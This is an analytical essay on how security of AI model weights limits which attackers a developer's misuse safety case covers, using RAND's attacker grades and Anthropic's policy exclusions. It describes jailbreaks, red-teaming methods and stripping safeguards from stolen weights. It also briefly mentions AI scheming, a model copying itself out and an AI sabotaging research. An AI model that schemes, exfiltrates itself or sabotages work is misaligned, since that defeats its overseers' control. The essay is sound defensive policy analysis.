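# How weight security limits which attackers an AI misuse argument can cover

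## What a misuse argument claims, and why it assumes the weights are safe

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which determine what the model produces from a given input. Anyone with a copy of the files that store the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model or alter it by training it further.

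Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". Others keep the weights on servers they control and let customers send requests through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's own software query the model. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples) through the API, so customers can use the altered model without holding its weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lays out the options between fully closed and fully open.

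Hosting matters for safety because every request and answer passes through machines the developer controls. The developer can block an answer, close an account, or fix the model for all users at once. None of this works with published weights. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, as Bengio and colleagues point out, and the developer cannot make them install a fix.

A misuse argument is a structured case, with evidence, that a deployed model will not significantly help people cause a stated harm. It is one kind of safety case, a format that AI developers borrowed from other industries. If tests show that the model cannot give such help, the argument can rest mostly on those tests. But as models improve, developers find it harder to rule out that a model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack. When tests cannot rule this out, the developer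 has to argue that its safeguards prevent people from getting that help.

A safety case has four parts. The claim is a statement about a system in a particular setting, for example that a public chatbot will not raise the expected number of deaths from engineered pathogens above some figure. The argument breaks this claim into smaller ones and explains how they together support it. Evidence (test results, expert judgement, written commitments) supports the smaller claims. Assumptions are what the writer takes as given. If an assumption is false, the main claim can be wrong even when every test result is correct, so a reviewer has to look for unstated assumptions as well as stated ones.

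### From red-teaming to a risk estimate

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through such an argument for an imaginary developer. The developer's model would give real help with some large-scale harm if it had no safeguards, so the developer cannot argue that the model is incapable of helping. The top claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, does not increase risk in a given class above a threshold T. The measure of risk is expected harm, such as deaths per year or financial damage.

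Three claims support it:

- The assistant can push risk past the threshold only by helping novices along one known pathway to harm.
- If the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its own procedures, the risk along that pathway stays below the threshold.
- The safeguards will stay in place for as long as the model is on offer.

A "novice" here is a person with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An "attempt" is more than two weeks of work towards the harm.

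Nearly all of the evidence concerns the second claim, and it starts with red-teaming, in which the developer pays or otherwise rewards people to try to get around the safeguards. Specialists in the harm write a set of requests that a real attacker would need answered. Each red-teamer tries to get answers, and the developer grades every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards). The developer then plots, for each red-teamer, requests fulfilled against time spent on evasion. A red-teamer who keeps losing accounts produces little data, so the developer leaves the account open, tells the red-teamer when a ban would have occurred, and adds time to their total. The developer determines how much time to add by having a second red team try to get past the identity checks.

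An "uplift model" turns these curves into a risk figure, uplift being the extra help an attacker gets from the AI. Experts estimate the number of attempts *a*, the damage *D* from a successful one, the distribution *f(t)* of the time attackers will put in, and the probability *p(t)* that an attempt succeeds after time *t*. Then:

Risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer works this out for a world without the assistant and for a world with the safeguarded assistant. The difference is the uplift. Safeguards enter the sum through *p(t)* alone. If an attacker makes *Q* useful requests a day, and evading the safeguards for *r* requests takes an extra time *E(r)*, then:

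p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unsafeguarded(r/Q)

In the estimate, safeguards reduce risk only by delaying attackers. Suppose an attacker needs 100 answers and can get five a day. Without safeguards, the work takes 20 days. If evading the safeguards takes another 60 days, the attacker needs 80 days to reach the same chance of success, and many people who would have spent three weeks on the project will have quit by then.

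Red-teaming before release cannot show that risk will stay low, because many more people look for vulnerabilities afterwards. The hypothetical developer therefore keeps testing, and commits to correcting the deployment within one month if it sees risk approaching the threshold. Clymer and colleagues checked whether a month is fast enough by simulating a sudden collapse of the safeguards, in which someone publishes a universal jailbreak (a trick that gets the model to answer almost any request). With their example settings, risk takes three months to cross the threshold, but they describe the simulation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. The approach also works only for harms that take an attacker weeks of interaction with the assistant. They leave open how to handle harms that need only a few answers.

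### Which safeguards survive a theft

The imaginary developer has six safeguards. It trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests and checks customers' identities. It uses separate models, called classifiers, to detect and block harmful text in both requests and answers. It bans repeat offenders and reports the worst of them to the authorities. It pays for reports of jailbreaks, and every 24 hours it retrains the assistant and the classifiers on the jailbreaks found so far.

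If someone copies the weights and runs them elsewhere, the classifiers, logs and account system stay behind on the developer's servers. Protections like these, which work only while the developer hosts the model, are called API safeguards. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) states that guard models on inputs and outputs remain useful at deployment but cannot prevent anyone from changing the weights. But trained refusals, and gaps in the model's knowledge that come from filtering its training data, are part of the weights, so they go wherever the weights go.

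The usual ways of classifying safeguards do not quite separate those that remain in a stolen model from those that do not. Clymer and colleagues distinguish "gating" a capability, which means keeping users from something the model can do, from "shaping" it, which means making sure the model cannot do it. Refusals and monitoring both count as gating, but a stolen model keeps its refusals and loses the monitoring. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, comes closer in its report on frontier mitigations. Two of its categories, capability limitation and behavioural alignment, change the model itself, while two others, detection and access control, operate outside it. The report does not cover organisational security, so it does not explain how the weights are protected from theft.

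| Safeguard | Where it works | In a stolen copy |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | Developer's servers | Absent |
| Monitoring and logs | Developer's servers | Absent |
| Identity checks, bans, reports to the authorities | Developer's account system | Absent |
| Patches made before the theft | Partly in the classifiers, partly in the weights | Only the part in the weights |
| Patches made after the theft | Hosted model only | Absent |
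| Trained refusals | Weights | Present, but open to alteration |
| Filtered training data | Weights, as missing knowledge | Present, but open to alteration |
| Unlearning (training that suppresses a specific ability) | Weights | Present, but open to alteration |

Patching takes two rows because theft removes only part of its protection. A stolen copy keeps any fixes the developer trained into the model before the theft, but jailbreaks discovered later will keep working on it unless whoever holds the copy fixes them.

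Safeguards in a model's weights may not hold once the weights are stolen. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could remove these safeguards and redistribute the model at scale. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) acknowledges that a sophisticated attacker with the weights could plausibly fine-tune the model to undo Anthropic's removal of dangerous training data.

### What the argument takes for granted

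An attacker can get harmful help from a hosted model in two broad ways: through the developer's own service (the hosted route) or through a stolen copy of the weights (the theft route). Clymer and colleagues analyse the hosted route in detail and never mention theft. They limit their scope to protections that developers apply to assistant APIs. They name one alternative, making society more resilient to misuse, but leave it out.

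The part of the argument that comes closest to addressing weight theft is the claim that safeguards will stay in place. The evidence for this claim is the developer's commitment to its own procedures and a single sentence stating that no outside actor "seems likely to be motivated and capable of removing safeguards". That sentence could refer only to tampering with the live service, or it could also cover theft, since a thief removes the API safeguards from the copy. Either way, it is a judgement with no security test behind it and no description of the actors it rules out.

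The omission matters in the uplift model because, for someone with a stolen copy, *E(r)* no longer includes any time lost to classifiers, bans or patches. It includes only the effort of getting past the refusals, so *p(t)* moves back towards its unsafeguarded curve. The model has no term for the effort of the theft itself. Theft is also worse than the paper's worst case, the simulated collapse after a universal jailbreak. That collapse is tolerable because the developer can still restrict access within the month, but the developer cannot restrict access to a copy on somebody else's machines.

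In the paper's defence, its attackers are novices with less than $30,000, who are unlikely to break into a leading AI company themselves. But they could download the weights if someone more capable stole them and then leaked, sold or gave them away (secondary spread).

Safeguards can also fail to stay in place without anyone stealing the weights. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports, citing Anthropic's August risk report, that the company's bioweapon classifiers were off during those chats and that Anthropic downgraded its February verdict as a result. This failure was on the hosted side, and the developer could correct it by switching the classifiers on.

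*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) states the assumption about theft explicitly, although it concerns scheming and sets catastrophic misuse aside. Scheming here means that an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. One of the paper's proposed arguments is that control measures, such as monitoring the system's actions, would prevent disaster even if the system tried to get around them. One condition for this argument, listed under its own heading, is that the system is secure from tampering and theft. The argument holds only if the measures are always in use, and a thief could redeploy the system without them. The same reasoning applies to misuse. The paper repeats the condition for arguments that rely on the system's good intentions, because those also fail if somebody alters the model.

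Balesni and colleagues also say that security must be strong enough to match the interest of likely attackers, including human and AI insiders and the most capable state institutions. For details, they refer readers to 2024 work by the US research organisation RAND, which grades attackers and defences on five-step scales. They do not show that any developer meets the condition, but stating it lets a reviewer ask for the missing evidence.

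Misuse arguments may leave out theft partly because developers treat protection against misuse and protection against theft as separate categories. When Anthropic announced its stricter ASL-3 protections in 2025, it described deployment measures as aimed at misuse and security controls as aimed at the theft of weights. In its February 2026 report, however, Anthropic counts weight security among its defences against misuse for chemical and biological weapons, along with the classifiers and the bounty for jailbreaks. The report lists eight ways an attacker might get sustained help from a model, one of them redacted, and two of the eight involve theft. In one, the attacker steals the weights for private use. In the other, a thief makes a version without safeguards widely available, and a different attacker uses it.

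Anthropic judges the first very challenging for most attackers. It also considers the second unlikely, because the thief would also have to spread the model without Anthropic noticing and acting to shut it down. Under the standard it recommends for the whole industry, a developer should likewise argue that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe through its products "or via theft of model weights". But Anthropic's security judgement excludes sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers, so any conclusion about misuse that relies on it must exclude them too.

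A claim about misuse through the developer's hosted service assumes that the developer keeps control of the weights. It therefore covers only attackers who can't steal them.

To state which attackers a misuse argument covers, a writer has to sort them into adversary classes, groups that differ in skill, resources, access and aim. The combined bound is the set of adversary classes against which the developer has defended every route to the harm. Suppose a developer's API safeguards hold against both criminal gangs and state laboratories, but its weight security holds only against the gangs. The combined bound then includes only the gangs, and better API safeguards would not add the laboratories, because they could still steal the weights. The gangs remain within the bound only as long as nobody gives them a stolen copy of the weights.

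## Describing attackers on a scale that fits both routes

To work out a combined bound, a writer has to rank attackers by strength. Security specialists rank them by how well they can break into a company, while misuse specialists rank them mostly by how much they know about the harmful subject and how long they will keep trying. The same attacker can be high on one ranking and low on the other.

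### RAND's five grades of attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) provides the scale for break-ins. The report draws on published sources and interviews with 32 experts, including government security staff and employees of AI companies. Each grade, called an operational capacity (OC), describes an operation by the people, time and money behind it and what the attackers start with.

| Grade | People | Time | Budget | Expertise and starting position |
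|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Some limited professional security expertise; no infrastructure or access |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Broadly capable in security; personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million | Experienced professionals with major infrastructure but no access; or an insider with far fewer resources but significant access |
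| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million | Specialists in hacking, human intelligence and physical operations; vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion | Expertise years ahead of public knowledge; state infrastructure and access built up over decades |

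The figures are rough ceilings, and the steps between them are uneven. The budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2 but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3. A group with $3 million falls between OC3 and OC4. RAND treats the grades as thresholds along a continuum, so the writer has to choose a grade for such a group, and the higher one is safer.

Each grade describes an operation, so the same attacker can appear at several grades. A capable hacker group counts as OC2 when it attacks without a particular target. The top cyber nations can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only the handful of operations they care about most count as OC5. A writer who lists "a state" as an attacker therefore also has to say how badly that state wants the weights.

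RAND defines each grade as having all the capacities of the grades below it, and acknowledges that this reduces several differences between attackers to a single number. The single number fits worst at OC3, which includes both disgruntled employees and outside gangs. RAND groups them because robust defence against either takes a similar investment, but the measures overlap only partly, so a company could defend well against gangs and still lose its weights to one of its own researchers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same five grades to the theft of training techniques and design know-how, and also warns that OC3 is the most mixed grade.

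### How RAND judged what each grade can do

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, techniques that bring a thief closer to the weights, in nine categories. Four of the categories cover ordinary digital intrusion: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, breaking the access control system, and going around it, for example by finding a less secure copy of the weights. The other five are:

- attacks specific to AI, including distillation (training one model on the outputs of another)
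- access to well-protected data or networks, for example by reading a machine's electromagnetic emissions
- physical entry, which runs from planting a device to a military takeover
- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, such as bribery, extortion or getting an agent hired.

RAND listed an attack vector if it found a real attack that used the vector, if most of the experts who commented thought the vector new but likely, or if several experts testified to unpublished cases. Some vectors are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

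The experts then judged how feasible each vector was for each grade of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND showed them tentative scores, collected their objections and held workshops to debate the results. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of the numbers RAND wanted. RAND describes the final scores as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion.

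A score is the rough likelihood that a single operation can carry out the attack against an average technology company with basic defences. The attack counts as successful if it directly helps the thief get closer to the weights, even if many steps remain. A high score for bribery therefore does not mean that a bribe would probably get the weights out, especially at a better-defended company. The score also takes into account whether attackers would accept the cost and risk, and it reflects the most capable attackers in the grade.

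Eight attack vectors score 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5. A company that plans only for criminals has no reason to defend against those eight, so a state could still use them.

RAND acknowledges that the scores are uncertain. Experts mostly agreed about digital intrusion and about the weaker attackers (OC1 to OC3), but disagreed much more about physical entry, suppliers, human intelligence and what states can do. RAND also gives reasons the scores may be too low. Attackers probably have techniques that defenders have never seen, and many of RAND's national security interviewees said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. States can also reuse hacking tools they have already built at little cost, so estimates based on the full cost of an attack underestimate them.

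Most of the analysis assumes the state is foreign and working in secret. A developer whose own government runs intelligence operations against people and companies at home would find its weights much harder to protect.

### What it means to "thwart" an attacker

RAND matches the five grades of attacker with five security levels (SLs). It describes a benchmark system for each level and lists the measures it estimates to be the minimum for that level.

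| Level | What RAND says of such a system | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Can likely thwart amateur attempts (OC1) | Multifactor authentication; access logs |
| SL2 | Can likely thwart most opportunistic professional efforts (OC2) | Weights kept on servers and off staff laptops; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Can likely thwart crime syndicates or insiders (OC3) | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying harder; an insider-threat programme |
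| SL4 | Can likely thwart most standard operations by leading institutions (OC4) | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; confidential computing, which protects the weights while they are in use |
| SL5 | Could plausibly claim to thwart most top-priority operations (OC5) | Weights on a completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone |

Each level includes everything in the levels below. RAND put each measure in the level matching the weakest grade of attacker for whom the vector it guards against scored above 1. It then adjusted the lists in further rounds with the experts. RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, partly to allow for defences that fail.

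RAND's security level definitions make weaker claims at the higher levels. An SL3 system can "likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of its attackers. None of the definitions gives a probability, so anyone making a misuse argument that needs one has to estimate it separately.

The number of attempts also matters. Suppose, for illustration, that a system stops 99% of OC4 operations and 100 independent operations target it. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. One success is enough, because the developer cannot get the weights back. So "thwarts most operations" is a much weaker claim than "keeps the weights safe from this class of attacker".

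The levels are also forecasts, because RAND based them on interviews, workshops and published sources and did not test them by building and attacking the benchmark systems. RAND says the benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3. On the higher levels, some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Given this disagreement, a claim to have stopped OC4 or OC5 attackers needs more support than a completed list of SL4 or SL5 measures.

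### The SL5 Standard

In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from the national security community. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) starts to turn the level into detailed requirements. The draft, version 0.1, comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that brings together security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. The task force aims for AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to put SL5 into effect within six months of deciding to. Meeting that goal depends on companies starting the slow work now.

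RAND listed measures, while Thiergart and colleagues write theirs as additions to a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency, so that companies that already follow the catalogue can see what they would have to change. Their first version covers only items that take years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

The design is a network with no outside connections. Within it, the systems that handle the most sensitive weights sit in "weight enclaves". Each enclave is inside a single building and runs only tested and signed code. A physical limit on outgoing data is meant to keep the weights in even if every other defence fails. Nobody works alone in the secure areas.

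The draft also covers more than RAND's study did, including research secrets and the integrity of the models. It treats an AI model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, but does not yet include measures specific to that threat.

Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can secure long-distance links between sites against a state. They also note that the makers of current AI chips leave physical attacks out of the threats they design for.

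The main difficulty for misuse arguments is which copies of the weights the design would protect. The design is intended for a company that uses its best models internally to automate AI research, and the isolated network serves development, training and internal use. But a misuse argument usually concerns a model that customers reach over the internet. RAND faced the same problem in 2024, when it exempted weights in production use from full isolation and called for more research on how to serve customers at SL5.

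RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic, concluding that organisations could already build SL5 facilities for running trained models with proven technology. But these facilities have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, uses that do not include public chatbots. If a developer announces SL5, a reviewer should ask whether it applies to the copies of the model that serve customers.

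### How misuse arguments rank attackers

Misuse arguments grade people by what they could do with the model's help. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapons concerns people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. The threshold for new types concerns a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading programmes. A model crosses this threshold if such a team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds. At a further threshold, for AI that automates research, Anthropic recommends protections that extend to misuse by users backed by top-tier states.

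The wording of Anthropic's policy changes between versions, so an argument should cite the version it relies on. In the policy's version history, Anthropic (2026) describes a March 2025 threshold about "moderately resourced state programs" and a May 2026 revision to the threshold for new weapons.

Clymer and colleagues also take persistence into account, through the time their novices are willing to put in.

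None of these descriptions includes the ability to break into a company. RAND's scale, by contrast, includes hackers, spies and people who can get into buildings, but no biologists or chemists.

The two rankings match poorly. The well-resourced team that Anthropic describes might have $5 million, which would fit OC4, but no one who knows how to hack. The novice that Clymer and colleagues describe, with just under $30,000, could have almost three times the budget of an OC2 operation but less security skill than an OC1 amateur. A ransomware gang may be a strong OC3 attacker and know no biology.

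Anthropic connects the two rankings at one point, by suggesting security roughly in line with SL4 once a model crosses the threshold for new weapons. It adds that the right level depends on the strongest plausible attackers, so the suggestion makes more sense as a judgement about which thieves the developer has to stop than as a claim that the well-resourced team is an OC4 attacker.

Skill also affects the two rankings differently. More hacking skill always makes theft easier. More scientific skill makes an attacker better at using the model's answers, but it also reduces the need for them. A state laboratory that can already make a known pathogen may gain almost nothing from a chatbot, and a novice may gain little because they cannot do the laboratory work. The people who gain most could be in between, so a developer has to measure the gain for each class of attacker.

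### Comparing classes one attribute at a time

Because no single number captures both kinds of strength, it is safer to describe each adversary class by five attributes:

1. **Hacking capacity.** Give the OC grade of the operation that the class would mount against this developer. Leave insiders out here, because they have their own entry.
2. **Domain skill.** Say how much the class knows about the field of the harm: nothing, an undergraduate degree, recent PhDs, or leading specialists.
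3. **Money.** RAND's budgets cover only the theft, so add what the class could spend on causing the harm, and how long it could afford to keep trying.
4. **Insider access.** List the systems that its members can already reach, or could reach through a bribe or a planted employee.
5. **Aim.** Say whether the class wants the harm itself, money or a strategic advantage, and what risks it would take.

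Class A then ranks at or above class B if A has at least as much of the first four attributes and would be willing to do whatever B would do. With h for hacking capacity, d for domain skill, m for money and I for the set of systems within reach, the first part is:

h(A) ≥ h(B), d(A) ≥ d(B), m(A) ≥ m(B), and I(A) contains I(B)

When all of this holds, A could try anything that B could try. A defence that stops A on a given route should then stop B on the same route, and the developer can test against A alone. If B is ahead on even one attribute, the classes have no order, and each needs its own evidence. (Mathematicians call this kind of ranking a partial order.)

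Suppose a gang can carry out an OC3 attack, has $1 million and knows no biology, while a small laboratory can manage only an OC1 attack but has $3 million and employs several recent PhDs. Neither ranks above the other. Evidence that the gang cannot steal the weights also applies to the laboratory, if neither has insider access and the laboratory would try nothing that the gang would not. But if the gang's members fail to get useful answers from the hosted model in tests, that is only weak evidence that trained biologists would fail, because biologists can ask better questions and spot wrong answers.

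The order of attackers applies only to their ability to get past defences, not to how much the model helps them, because scientific skill has a double effect. Even if PhDs gain little from a model, novices may gain a lot.

Attackers from different classes can also work together. If the gang sells stolen weights to the laboratory, the pair has the gang's hacking capacity and the laboratory's skill in biology. Where such a deal is plausible, the writer should add the pair as a separate class, with the higher of their two values for each attribute.

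### Four example classes

The entries below are starting points, and a real argument would replace them with evidence about the attackers its developer expects.

| Class | Hacking capacity | Domain skill | Money | Insider access | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | OC1 at most | Little or none | Under $30,000 | None | The harm itself |
| Funded criminal or terrorist group | Up to OC3 | From none to recent PhDs | Up to $1 million for the theft | None at first; may bribe or threaten staff | Money (criminals) or the harm (terrorists) |
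| State-backed team | OC4 | Often recent PhDs or better | Up to $10 million for the theft | Can recruit or place employees | Strategic advantage, perhaps a weapons programme |
| Top state's priority operation | OC5 | Leading specialists, if the state shares the weights with its laboratories | Up to $1 billion for the theft | Access developed over decades | Strategic advantage |

The novice is the easiest to place because they rank at or below the other three on each of the first four attributes. Defences that hold against a terrorist group with the same aim should therefore hold against the novice too. However, a novice with $30,000 could hire a professional hacker and so become an OC2 attacker with no knowledge of biology. The novice would still rank below the terrorist group, but evidence about OC1 attackers would no longer be enough.

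The funded group contains two classes, because criminals and terrorists want different things and may have very different skills. The writer can split the group, or keep it as one class and give it the highest value that any member has for each attribute. RAND does much the same with OC3, scoring the most capable attackers and listing every measure needed against any of them. A merged class is simpler to write about, but defences against it have to stop an attacker with both the best hackers and the best scientists, and such an attacker may not exist.

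The state-backed team has more hacking capacity than the funded group. If, as RAND assumes, each grade of attacker includes the abilities of the grades below, the team can also get whatever insider access the group can, so it normally ranks higher on the theft route. But a reviewer should test that assumption where the group already has a member inside the company, since the state-backed team would still have to recruit or place one.

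There is no such order on the hosted route. A terrorist group might include trained biologists, while a state's hacking unit might have neither biologists nor a laboratory. The two also accept different risks. A state that fears retaliation may hold back from a mass killing that terrorists would attempt, so evidence that states do not misuse a model does not show that terrorists won't.

By definition, the top state's priority operation has more hacking capacity, money and access than the state-backed team. It has more domain skill only if the state would pass the stolen weights to its scientists. The writer should also say whether each state is foreign to the developer, because a developer's own government can use legal and physical means that RAND's grades mostly leave out.

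On the theft route, the four classes of attacker can usually be ranked, so a developer can describe its security by the highest class it can stop. On the hosted route, the funded group has no fixed rank relative to the two state classes, so the developer has to name the people it tested against.

Suppose a developer's security stops OC3 attackers, including insiders, but its red-teamers only imitated novices. The funded group cannot steal the weights, but nobody has tested whether its biologists could get past the classifiers. The developer therefore has evidence on both routes only for novices. To include the group in the combined bound, the developer would have to repeat the red-teaming with trained biologists who have a larger budget and more time.

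All of these grades will go out of date. RAND scored what attackers could do at the time, and Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, expects AI models to make attackers with fewer resources increasingly capable. RAND defines each grade by comparison with a number of skilled people, so work done by AI should count towards an attacker's grade. If two criminals with AI agents can do what used to take ten experienced professionals several months, the writer should grade them as OC3.

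## Reading which attackers a developer's security target leaves out

A developer's security target is the set of adversary classes from which it says it aims to protect its weights. The combined bound should not include attackers outside the target unless the developer offers separate evidence about them, so a reviewer has to know exactly which attackers the target leaves out. This can take some work to establish. Anthropic's target, for example, is spread over a policy, the policy's footnotes and changelog, an announcement and two risk reports, and the wording varies. It is useful for practice because the company has published its exclusions, its reasons for them and a dated record of changes.

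Start with the summary sentence, then look for:

- the attackers that the developer names as covered
- the attackers that it names as excluded, and why
- footnotes attached to either list
- definitions of words such as "insider" and "sophisticated"
- the models that the target applies to, and the capability that triggers it
- changelog entries that move an attacker from one list to the other.

### The attackers ASL-3 covered in early 2025

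Anthropic groups its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In 2025, each level had a Deployment Standard and a Security Standard. ASL-2 was the baseline for all its models, and ASL-3 was the next level.

In version 2.1 of its policy, which took effect on 31 March 2025, Anthropic listed the attackers that the ASL-3 Security Standard covered. They were hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, the company's employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques.

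The main text excluded two groups. One was state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example by compromising an insider. The other was about ten non-state actors that have state-level resources or backing and can build new attacks from zero-days, which are software flaws not yet known to the maker. A footnote to "internal employees" also excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

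The summary at the front of a policy can differ from the list inside it. In the summary of version 2.2, Anthropic describes ASL-3 security as high protection against "non-state attackers". That description omits the untargeted state programmes that the full list includes, and it does not mention that the company excludes some non-state actors and some of its own staff.

ASL-3 includes untargeted state programmes, but this adds little. A state that tries to steal Claude's weights has to go after Anthropic or a company that holds the weights for it, and an operation against Anthropic counts as targeting. This mostly leaves states that break in by luck during a broader campaign. It would therefore be accurate but misleading for a misuse argument to say that ASL-3 covers "some state attackers".

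The category of about ten attackers is also hard to apply, because Anthropic defines it by both number and ability and does not name its members. If AI tools let 50 groups build attacks from zero-days, the number would no longer match the ability. A cautious reader would treat every group with the ability as excluded from the security target.

ASL-3 also differs from RAND's SL3, though the two are easy to confuse. SL3 covers insiders, while ASL-3 has always excluded some of them. Anthropic lists RAND's 2024 report among the guidance that ASL-3 security should follow where appropriate, but does not equate ASL-3 with any RAND level. Its description of ASL-2 security as able to "likely thwart most opportunistic attackers" is closer to RAND's wording, and almost the same as RAND's description of SL2.

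### The footnote of 14 May 2025

In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, effective 14 May 2025, Anthropic rewrote the footnote on employees to exclude all "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" from its security target. It also defined two kinds of insider risk. Basic risk comes from insiders who have neither persistent nor time-limited access to systems that process weights. Sophisticated risk comes from insiders who have persistent access or can request time-limited access.

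Whether an employee counts as a sophisticated insider depends entirely on access. A new engineer with no security experience counts if they can request an hour on the right server, while a former hacker in the finance department who cannot get onto that server is only a basic insider. Excluding sophisticated insiders therefore leaves out the employees who could most easily take the weights.

Suppose a researcher with access copies the weights to sell them, and no state is involved. This researcher was in scope under version 2.1, because the footnote excluded only people whom a state had compromised, but is out of scope under version 2.2.

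Better access controls do not bring sophisticated insiders back into scope. In its October 2024 plans for ASL-3, Anthropic said it would replace persistent, high-privilege access to weights with temporary access that carries the fewest permissions possible. This should make theft harder, but people who can request temporary access still count as sophisticated insiders, so the target excludes just as many people as before unless fewer can request access.

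Anthropic gives its reasons in the changelog. The main threat ASL-3 was meant to address was a model helping people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic expects this harm to come from many people using an unguarded model, which it considers more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It adds that few employees could steal the weights, so employees do not change the risk much. The other threat was a model that could do the work of a junior AI researcher. There, Anthropic was mainly worried that the AI would sabotage work from within, which requires no theft.

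The comparison with jailbreaks may be right, but it is awkward in a misuse argument, which has to show that jailbreaks are rare or short-lived. The better the developer shows this, the larger the share of the remaining risk that comes from theft. The small number of employees makes theft less likely, but it doesn't limit how many people can use the model afterwards. One employee who published the weights would give large numbers of people the unguarded model that Anthropic is worried about. The company's reasoning works better for an employee who steals a copy and keeps it.

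Later that month Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time, for Claude Opus 4, as a precaution before it had determined whether the model needed the extra protection. In the announcement, Anthropic described the standard as suitable against "sophisticated non-state attackers" and said it would keep improving defences against more sophisticated insiders. Because the footnote had already changed, Anthropic never released a model under the narrower exclusion.

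### Whose staff count as insiders?

The footnote defines two kinds of insider but not "insider" itself. This matters because other companies run much of the hardware. Anthropic's February 2026 report lists Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms among the places where customers can use its major models. An employee of one of these companies might be able to access the weights without having worked for Anthropic.

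In an online exchange about version 2.2, a critic of the policy argued that "insiders" means Anthropic's own staff, or at most its contractors. On this reading, executives at a cloud company who ordered their staff to copy the weights from its data centres would be committing corporate espionage, which Anthropic's security target covers. The critic concluded that Anthropic had promised more than it could deliver.

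The critic also did not think a cloud company could count as one of the ten or so excluded non-state actors. It would not be acting for a state, and it would not need a zero-day because it has physical access to the machines. There are also probably more than ten companies with that much hacking ability. The critic added that counting a partner's staff as insiders leads to odd results. Under that reading, Anthropic could give its weights to the head of a rival company, ask for a promise not to use them, and still comply with its policy.

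An Anthropic employee replied that the May 2025 change had put the scenario out of scope. The employee read "insider" as anyone with authorised access, citing a US government definition of insider threats. People with authorised access are hard to defend against for similar reasons wherever they work, and Anthropic already has its own motives for vetting them and limiting their number. At this level of capability, the main concern was individual terrorists or small groups, and theft by a cloud company would add little to that risk. But the employee acknowledged that this reading might be unusual and promised to push for clearer wording in the next version.

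The critic estimated that the broad reading excludes 2,000 to 3,000 people, while most readers would expect it to exclude 50 to 100. Both figures are rough guesses. The critic also thought it could be reasonable for Anthropic to leave large American competitors out of its target, as long as it said so clearly.

The policy's text gives the critic some support. The footnote is attached to "internal employees", and Anthropic separately requires itself to document how models in a partner's environment will meet the same security criteria. That requirement would have less effect if everyone at the partner with access to the weights were already out of scope. But an outsider cannot settle the question, because Anthropic says in version 2.1 that it will resolve unintended ambiguities according to the judgement of its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy.

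In a misuse argument, it is safer to assume the broader exclusion, because the developer may never have meant to offer the extra protection that the narrow reading implies. A writer inside the company can avoid this assumption by naming the cloud providers and saying whether their staff are in scope.

### The February 2026 report extends the exclusions to misuse

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic again excludes three groups of attackers from the scope of its ASL-3 safeguards: state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state actors with state-level resources, and sophisticated insiders. Under Section 7.6, the safeguards should be robust to persistent attempts at misuse and keep the weights highly protected against theft by most attackers. The exclusion applies to both aims.

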